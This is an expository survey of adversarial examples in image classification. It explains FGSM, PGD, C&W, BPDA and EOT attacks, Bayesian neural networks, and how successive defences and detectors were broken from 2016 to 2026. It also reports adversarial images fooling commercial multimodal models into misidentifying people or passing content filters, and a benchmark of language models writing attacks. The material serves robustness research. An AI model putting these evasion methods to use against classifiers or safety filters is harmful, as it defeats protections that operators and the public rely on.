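# Why no proven general defence against adversarial examples exists, and whether Bayesian inference offers a route to robust image classification

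## Adversarial examples, defences and Bayesian classifiers: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "ostrich". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled pictures until the network labels most of them correctly. An adversarial example is a picture to which somebody has deliberately made a small change so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though the true class is still the same. A defence is any change to the classifier, its training or the handling of its inputs that is intended to make adversarial examples impossible or hard to produce. Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, including a group based on Bayesian statistics that replace the single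 trained network with a weighted average of the predictions of many networks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from images that a network labelled correctly and used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in networks ranging from small classifiers of handwritten digits to AlexNet, a large classifier of photographs, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich. Attacks on simpler systems are older. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, trace early cases to 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credit Biggio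 and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in 2013.

The 2013 paper compared optimised changes with random noise on a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. Changes chosen by an optimiser, averaging 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so the harmful changes lie in rare directions that an optimiser can find but random noise is unlikely to hit. The paper also tested whether altered images that fool one network fool others. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 units per layer caused 20.3% errors in the 100-unit network and 38.2% in a linear classifier. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so the quirks of one training run are unlikely to explain the effect.

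### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Here $x$ is the list, scaled so that each value lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the list of changes made to it. A norm measures the size of $\delta$ as a single number. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed, and the set of all images within that limit of $x$ is the norm ball around $x$.

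Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, give the definition now in common use. The attacker looks for the change that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label. If the classifier mislabels $x+\delta$, that image is an adversarial example. (Strictly, any mislabelled image in the ball will do. The maximisation is the way to look for one.) Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round: they fixed the wrong label and minimised the $L_2$ size of the change. Their version measures how far away the nearest error lies, and the later one settles whether there is an error within a given distance.

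The usual $L_\infty$ limits come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in near black and white, and 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limit must be small enough that the image still shows its true class. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, but Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier could therefore be 70% accurate against the strongest attack at that limit.

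A limit in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change with an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. An $L_2$ limit of 1.74 allows that change, but it also allows an attacker to turn a single black pixel white and leave the rest of the picture alone.

### Why small changes add up: a linear example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear classifier has this weakness if its input is long enough. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. To raise the score as much as possible under an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, an attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every value with a negative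 weight. The score then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

With 3,072 inputs, weights of either +0.01 or −0.01, and $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031), the absolute weights sum to 30.72. The score can therefore move by $0.031 \times 30.72$, or about 0.96, while no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. That is enough to turn a score of 0.9 negative. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less. The effect grows with the number of inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size the score could move by 47.

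Neural networks are not linear, but near a given image one can treat the loss as if it were. This gives the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value, and standard training software computes it in one backward pass through the network. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, FGSM is the strongest possible attack, and at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network it only approximates the strongest attack, yet at the same $\varepsilon$ one network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

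Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. That is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports exact measurements of how networks behave along a straight line through the input space. A normal image and its attacked version lay in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The combined effect of many small changes still explains why inputs with many dimensions are so open to attack, but it does not fully explain which changes make a real network fail.

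### Projected gradient descent

If the loss bends, one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and corrects the direction each time. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the norm ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
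4. Pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times. Then, if time allows, start again elsewhere in the ball and keep the best attack.

Steps 2 to 4 can be written as $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Without the projection, the attack could leave the permitted region, since the steps can add up to 14.

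A hill-climbing search like this can get stuck on a minor peak, so Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same, and none was far higher than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks cannot find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. But a failed PGD attack does not prove that an image has no adversarial examples nearby, and the conjecture itself is unproven.

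### What the attacker may do and know

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, since no experiment could refute the claim without one. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. For example, if a defence is claimed to withstand $L_2$ changes up to 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with some other kind of change has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim.

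Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and its defence. The defender may still keep a key-like secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, provided the attacker knows how the system draws them. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or develops the attack on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target. A defence that survives white-box attacks also survives black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

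An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Testing a defence only with a standard attack at standard settings is not enough, because that attack was tuned on earlier defences. Some defences merely make the gradient useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples even though they still exist.

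Authors use the word "robust" for at least three different results, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In the weakest sense, a classifier is robust if it withstood the particular attacks tried on it. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried. Because a stronger attack may exist, this figure is only an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, but successively stronger attacks reduced this to 56.1% (FGSM), 50.0% (seven steps of PGD) and 45.8% (twenty steps of PGD).

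Surviving a serious adaptive attack is much better evidence of robustness, because someone who understood the defence tried to defeat it and failed. But the result also depends on that person's ingenuity. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks can never quite do.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the prediction for a given image. This guarantee holds against any attack, including attacks invented later, but it does not cover changes beyond the limit.

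### What a proven general defence would need

"Proven" asks for a guarantee of this last sort. "General" asks for three further things.

The classifier has to be accurate enough to use, because a program that labels every picture "cat" is provably and perfectly robust. In practice, when Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for everything.

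A general defence has to work on natural images. Handwritten digits, such as those in the MNIST dataset, are a poor test because each pixel is roughly either ink or paper, with a wide gap between the two. According to Feng and colleagues, researchers widely accept that many defences that look good on MNIST fail to carry over to other data.

A general defence also has to cover all changes that leave the true class intact, and a norm ball contains only a small fraction of these. Shifting a photograph of a dog by three pixels, or tilting it slightly, changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, especially along edges and in the fur, but the photograph still shows a dog. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs, and they report that people who evaded a commercial detector of phishing pages mostly used cropping, masking and blurring.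 Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance inside a norm ball a necessary but not a sufficient condition for robustness. Carlini and colleagues defend the norm ball on the same ground, since a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A proof needs a precise description of the set it covers, but nobody has a formula for "every picture that still shows a dog", and such a formula would already solve the classification problem.

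The claim that no proven general defence exists should therefore be read to mean only that nobody has demonstrated a method that meets all four conditions together. Defences can still have an effect, and there are proofs, but according to Feng and colleagues these hold only for changes much smaller than the usual limits. The claim also does not imply that such a defence is impossible, since showing that would take a separate theorem.

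### Bayesian classification

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights and discards many others that would have fitted the training images about as well. Bayesian inference keeps all the settings and counts each in proportion to its plausibility.

The procedure starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $D$:

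$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior, in which settings that made the observed labels likely have gained probability at the expense of the others. A network whose weights have a posterior distribution instead of single values is a Bayesian neural network (BNN). To label a new image $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings in proportion to their posterior probability, and this average is the posterior predictive:

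$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

For example, suppose there are only two possible settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half. If the training labels have probability 0.06 under A and 0.02 under B, they are three times as probable under A, so the posterior is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. If A gives a new picture a 90% chance of showing a cat and B gives it 10%, the posterior predictive probability of a cat is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$, which is 70%.

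(Bayes' rule can also enter in a different place. A generative classifier models how the images of each class arise and uses the rule to work back from an image to its class. It needs no distribution over weights.)

A real network has too many possible settings for anyone to compute the integral, so in practice a BNN is always an approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sample settings by simulating the motion of a particle that spends most of its time where the posterior is high. Its samples approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer. Feng and colleagues call it the "gold standard", but put its practical limit at networks with a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. It scales to large networks, but even the closest member may be far from the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout runs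 an image through the network several times, switching off a fresh random selection of units each time, and treats the spread of answers as if it came from the posterior. Feng and colleagues class it as a particularly simple kind of variational inference. If one of these approximations fails a robustness test, the exact posterior would not necessarily fail it too.

Averaging also yields a measure of uncertainty. In the toy case, the two settings gave 90% and 10%, and the posterior predictive was 70%. Suppose both settings give 70% for a second, blurred picture. The posterior predictive is again 70%, but the uncertainty now comes from the ambiguity of the image, and more training data might not help. With the first picture, the uncertainty is about which setting is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. The standard measure of it is the entropy of the averaged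 prediction (how spread out the probabilities are) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is about 0.41 bits for the first picture and zero for the blurred one.

People hoped that Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) would help against adversarial examples for two reasons. First, they might detect attacks. Natural images are commonly assumed to lie on or near a data manifold, a thin lower-dimensional set within the space of all possible pixel values, and an attack pushes an image off it into regions with no training data. There the plausible settings of the network's weights should disagree, epistemic uncertainty should rise, and the system could refuse to answer. Second, a change tailored to one network's weights might have little effect on the others, so their averaged prediction might stay correct even if each network could be fooled individually. Feng and colleagues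 grant that there are good reasons to expect some benefit in principle, but reject the claim that BNNs are inherently robust. Early evidence also cast doubt on averaging, which would help if each plausible network had different weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had found that networks trained on different data share many of them, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that model averaging did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

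### The state of defences in 2025 and 2026

The problem is still open, according to two recent papers. Rando and colleagues, whose main subject is language models, call even the "toy" problem of resisting small norm-bounded changes largely unsolved. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, say much the same of visual robustness in general and support this with experiments on the commercial systems of spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without access to the systems' weights or a new attack method, they made the systems misidentify people or let through images that a filter should have stopped, with success rates between 22% and 100%. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, so the two assessments are not independent.

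The NIST taxonomy, by different authors, reaches a similar conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues single out adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the approaches that have proven resilient. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean ones. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. It gives proofs of robustness to $L_2$ changes, though typically for only some of the test images. Formal verification checks a network by mathematical analysis and takes too much computation as networks grow. Vassilev and colleagues write that how to resist attack while keeping accuracy "remains an open problem". They add that researchers tended to test the many other defences in the literature against weak attackers, and that stronger attackers then broke them.

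## How proposed defences were broken, from 2016 to 2026

By 2016, defences were already going through the cycle that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which a defence does well against weak attackers and a stronger attacker then breaks it. Many of these defences failed because they hid adversarial examples from the usual search methods without removing them.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a change to how a network is trained. On one of their networks, it cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5%.

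The method works on the last step of a network. Here the network has a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

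1. Train a first network at a high temperature, for example $T = 100$.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". An untidy 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would discourage overfitting and make the network smoother. They found that the gradients used by attackers had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$, and they attributed the gain in robustness to this.

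But gradients can be tiny for reasons unrelated to robustness. During training, softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in a distilled network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one. Step 4 removes the division by 100, but the logits stay large.

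For example, an ordinary network given an image of a 7 might produce a logit of 4 for "seven" and 0 for "one" (ignoring the other digits). The probability of "one" is then about 1.8%, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to it. A distilled network might produce logits of 400 and 0, which makes the probability of "one" about $10^{-174}$. A computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and an attack that follows it cannot change the image. But the image may be no harder to move across the boundary between "seven" and "one" than before. If the attacker divides both logits by 100 before computing the gradient, they return to 4 and 0, and the gradient is no longer zero.

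Carlini and Wagner did this, with two other small changes, to an attack by Papernot's group that alters a few pixels at a time. On handwritten digits, the repaired attack made the distilled network give a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. The comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. In the same month, July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted FGSM. FGSM uses only the gradient, so it would be expected to fail if the gradient had been rounded to zero.

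The episode led to a better attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulas for what an attacker should minimise. The usual choice, the cross-entropy loss, came out worst, and the changes it found were about three times as large as those from the best formula. Their final version bypasses softmax and works on the logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

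Here $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The inner expression is the lead of the highest-scoring other class over $t$, and it falls below zero once $t$ wins. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead $t$ must be before the search stops trying to increase its lead. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the full expression and the size of the change to the image. It found an adversarial example for every image tried on undefended networks, and its changes were 2 to 10 times smaller in the $L_2$ norm than those of the best earlier attacks. Researchers call it the C&W attack, and it soon caused problems for other defences.

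### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 several groups had switched from trying to label attacked images correctly to trying to detect them, so that the system could refuse to answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested each of the ten detectors from the first seven papers on this approach against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even when the attacker did not know that there was a detector. Carlini and Wagner treated a detector as defeated if the attacker could still make adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs that looked the same as the originals. By that standard, all ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector and its weights. Five did not increase the average $L_2$ change the attacker needed, three increased it slightly, and two increased it only on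 simple images.

Their method for getting past a detector is simple and has been useful ever since. One of the ten was a second network trained to tell natural images from attacked ones. The attacker treats "attacked" as an eleventh class alongside the ten real ones and gives it the score

$$(z_D + 1)\cdot\max_i z_i,$$

where $z_D$ is the detector's output, positive when it raises the alarm. With an alarm, the eleventh class beats all the others, and without one it loses to the best of them. The classifier and the detector have become a single classifier with eleven classes, and the C&W attack can look for an image that lands in a chosen class among the first ten. It succeeded every time on handwritten digits, while the average change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

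Other detectors relied on quirks of the data or of older attacks. One group had found that attacked digits have unusual values along the last principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. The difference is real, but it arises because MNIST images have a border of pixels that are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks add faint grey there. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and colour photographs showed no such difference.

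A detector based on kernel density estimation checked whether the network's internal features for an image resembled those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images looked more typical than their originals by this measure. Another detector used the outputs of the network's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks. It caught only 81% of C&W attacks, which made no attempt to evade it, and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images. A third defence blurred the image before classifying it. Blurring acts as another layer of the network, and an attacker who included it when computing the gradient needed no larger changes to the image than before.

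The most resistant of the ten defences used dropout to measure a network's uncertainty. Attackers had to make changes about five times larger to evade it on CIFAR-10, though these were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one that was "not completely broken".

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. They attacked a combination of detectors and a scheme called feature squeezing, which compares a network's outputs on the original image and on simplified copies. Attacks designed for the combinations beat them with small changes to the image, and an ensemble was not significantly harder to beat than its individual parts. Adversarial examples made for one detector also tended to fool others.

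### Gradient masking and the defences of ICLR 2018

PGD and the C&W attack both need a gradient that points roughly towards an adversarial example. Distillation had removed the gradient by rounding, and the defences that followed did so in other ways, often without their designers noticing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference, that were claimed without proof to be robust against a white-box attacker. Seven of the nine depended on gradient masking. The paper describes three forms of gradient masking and a way to overcome each.

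A gradient is shattered if it does not exist, is wrong, or is no use to an attacker. Thermometer encoding shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ten binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.68 leaves the row the same, but changing it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. The encoding's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where a digit changes. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255) was 50%, and 80% in combination with adversarial training.

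Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get past a component that has no useful gradient. To compute a gradient, software first runs the image forward through the network, then works backward from the loss to the pixels. In BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence forward but substitutes a similar, smooth function for the component on the way back. For thermometer encoding, the substitute replaces each jump with a ramp. Components such as JPEG compression return nearly the same image they receive, so the attacker can treat them on the backward pass as if they changed nothing. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack became far weaker or stopped working.

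BPDA reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding alone to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combination did worse because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

A gradient is random (or "stochastic") if the defence makes random choices each time it runs. One defence for large photographs resized the picture by a random amount and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool one particular resizing, and the next run uses another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over several draws:

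$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

where each $t_i$ is one random transformation and $f$ is the classifier. The parts of the gradient that depend on a particular draw tend to cancel, and the part that all draws share remains. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence called stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in the network. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. EOT brought it to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues required each attacked image to fool the classifier ten times out of ten.

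Gradients vanish or explode if a defence passes the image through a very long chain of computation. Calculating the gradient means multiplying together one factor for each step. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000. Gradients this small or large are of little use to an attacker. Purification defences, which first clean up the image, often cause this problem because they run an optimisation loop on it.

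An attacker can get around this problem by reparameterisation. If the defence cleans an image $x$ with a loop $g(x)$, the attacker looks for a function $h$ whose outputs are already clean, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of over pixels, and can leave the loop out of the gradient because it does not change these images.

Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. It replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. The researchers used reparameterisation to find adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. If the replacement were exact, it would leave those examples unchanged, and accuracy would be 0%. In practice it is imprecise and shifts the images slightly, which undoes many of the attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded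 on 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%.

| Defence (ICLR 2018) | Why gradients failed | What the attacker did | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG, quilting and others) | shattered, partly random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality detector | shattered | high-confidence attack on the bare classifier | 5% |
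| Stochastic activation pruning | random | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |

The figures are for each defence alone, without adversarial training, and the datasets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The paper counts six "complete" breaks and one partial break, and the six completely broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The two defences without masking were adversarial training in the form used by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47%, and a variant that kept 15% at a smaller limit. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what its original paper had claimed.

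They also listed signs by which authors can recognise masking in their own results:

- FGSM, with its single step, does better than an attack with many steps. The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. It could have replaced the whole picture, so the search is at fault.
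- Trying random points inside the norm ball turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding already showed a sign of masked gradients. Adversarial examples made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues warn that their five tests may not cover every case, so a defence that passes them all may still be masking its gradients.

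### Thirteen more in 2020

Testing standards improved after this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, and broke all thirteen.

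"Broke" has a weaker meaning here than in the 2018 study. The aim was to show that the original tests had overstated robustness, so an attack counted if it brought accuracy substantially below the published figure. Tramèr and colleagues add that most of the defences gave no robustness at all, with accuracy falling to that of the undefended baseline model. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all accepted that the attack worked except those of one defence, who did not reply.

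Many adaptive tests failed, often because researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own defence. Another common reason was the choice of loss, the number an attack tries to maximise. The loss can be misleading even if the attack finds its exact maximum.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that several evaluations had used inconsistent losses. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, gives each a score that is positive when it is fooled, and maximises the sum. An image scoring 10 on the classifier and −1 on the detector totals 9, while an image scoring 1 on each totals 2. Only the second image is a successful attack, but even a perfect search would return the first.

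An attacker can evade a detector without optimising against its score. The attacker picks a natural picture of another class, say a truck, and alters a picture of a dog until its features at some inner layer of the network match those of the truck picture. A detector that relies on those features then does not flag the altered picture, because they are the features of a natural image.

Some of the thirteen defences had no usable gradient, and one was designed that way. It kept only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and set the others to zero. A tiny change in the image altered which outputs were kept, so the prediction changed abruptly. This stopped ordinary gradient attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. Against such defences, black-box attacks that use only the classifier's scores or final decisions can work better than white-box gradient attacks.

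Often only one or two components of a complicated defence mattered, and attacking those alone was more effective than attacking the whole defence. The paper's attacks are consistently simpler than those in the defences' original evaluations, and none needed a new technique. As with thermometer encoding, several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

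No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis.

### AutoAttack, and why a fixed suite is not enough

In the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth uses no gradients and instead tries random square patches, keeping those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

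AutoAttack avoids several mistakes of earlier evaluations. It does not depend on the defender choosing a good step size, its second loss is less sensitive to the scale of the logits, which defensive distillation exploited, and its random search can sometimes reveal that a defence is masking gradients. But Croce and Hein fixed the four attacks before the next defence existed. If a component of a new defence makes all four fail, an adaptive attacker can remove it, replace it with a smooth approximation or change the loss to suit, but AutoAttack cannot.

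"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 paper by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that looked very promising. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from several layers of the network, and combines these predictions using a rule called CrossMax. Roughly, CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer can dominate, then takes a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. These results would have put the defence near or above the best known, even though it used no adversarial training.

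It also had unusual supporting evidence. When an attacker starts from a blank image and changes it without limit until the network classifies it as a cat, the result is noise for most networks, but for this one it had the features of a cat. Earlier researchers had seen gradients that produced meaningful features like these in networks that really were robust. Such gradients also suggested that gradient descent was working properly.

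Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, retrained the defence from its published code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then ran two existing tests for gradient masking. In the first, they plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they averaged over the defence's random choices. In the second, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation found these planted examples only 60% of the time, so it must have been missing real ones too.

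Their own attack used no new technique. The first version of the paper gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each addition, measured on 100 images:

- Plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%, already lower than AutoAttack.
- Attacking a copy of the network with a simple average in place of CrossMax, and then using the resulting images against the real defence, left 32.6%.
- Averaging gradients over the random choices (EOT) left 27.5%.
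- A few more PGD steps against the real defence, starting from those images, left 19.8%.
- Repeating this last stage several times left 3.5%.

The revised version of the paper reports a smaller drop in accuracy, to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The CIFAR-100 figure is far below the 48% that remained under AutoAttack, but well above the 1% expected from guessing, so the defence may still have some effect there. Another group published a similar attack at about the same time.

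Among the early steps, removing CrossMax made the biggest difference. A fixed attack suite cannot do this because it cannot detect CrossMax. The case also shows that meaningful gradients are not evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that robust models often have such gradients, but that models without robustness can have them too.

Leonid Boytsov and colleagues reported an even wider gap in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They built ensembles that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Judged by that figure alone, the ensembles would have seemed to be among the most robust classifiers ever made, but they kept only 18.2% accuracy under an adaptive attack.

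A high AutoAttack score is therefore most informative for defences similar to those the suite works well on, mainly networks with ordinary gradients and no random steps. For a defence with a new kind of component, the score mostly measures how well the suite handles that component. A low score is always informative, because each failure comes with an image that anyone can check.

### Can machines do the attacking?

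If an expert needs weeks to break a defence, most defences will never get an expert's attention. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can break defences instead. A model receives the code of a defence and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples within the limit. The score is easy to verify by running the defended classifier on the resulting images.

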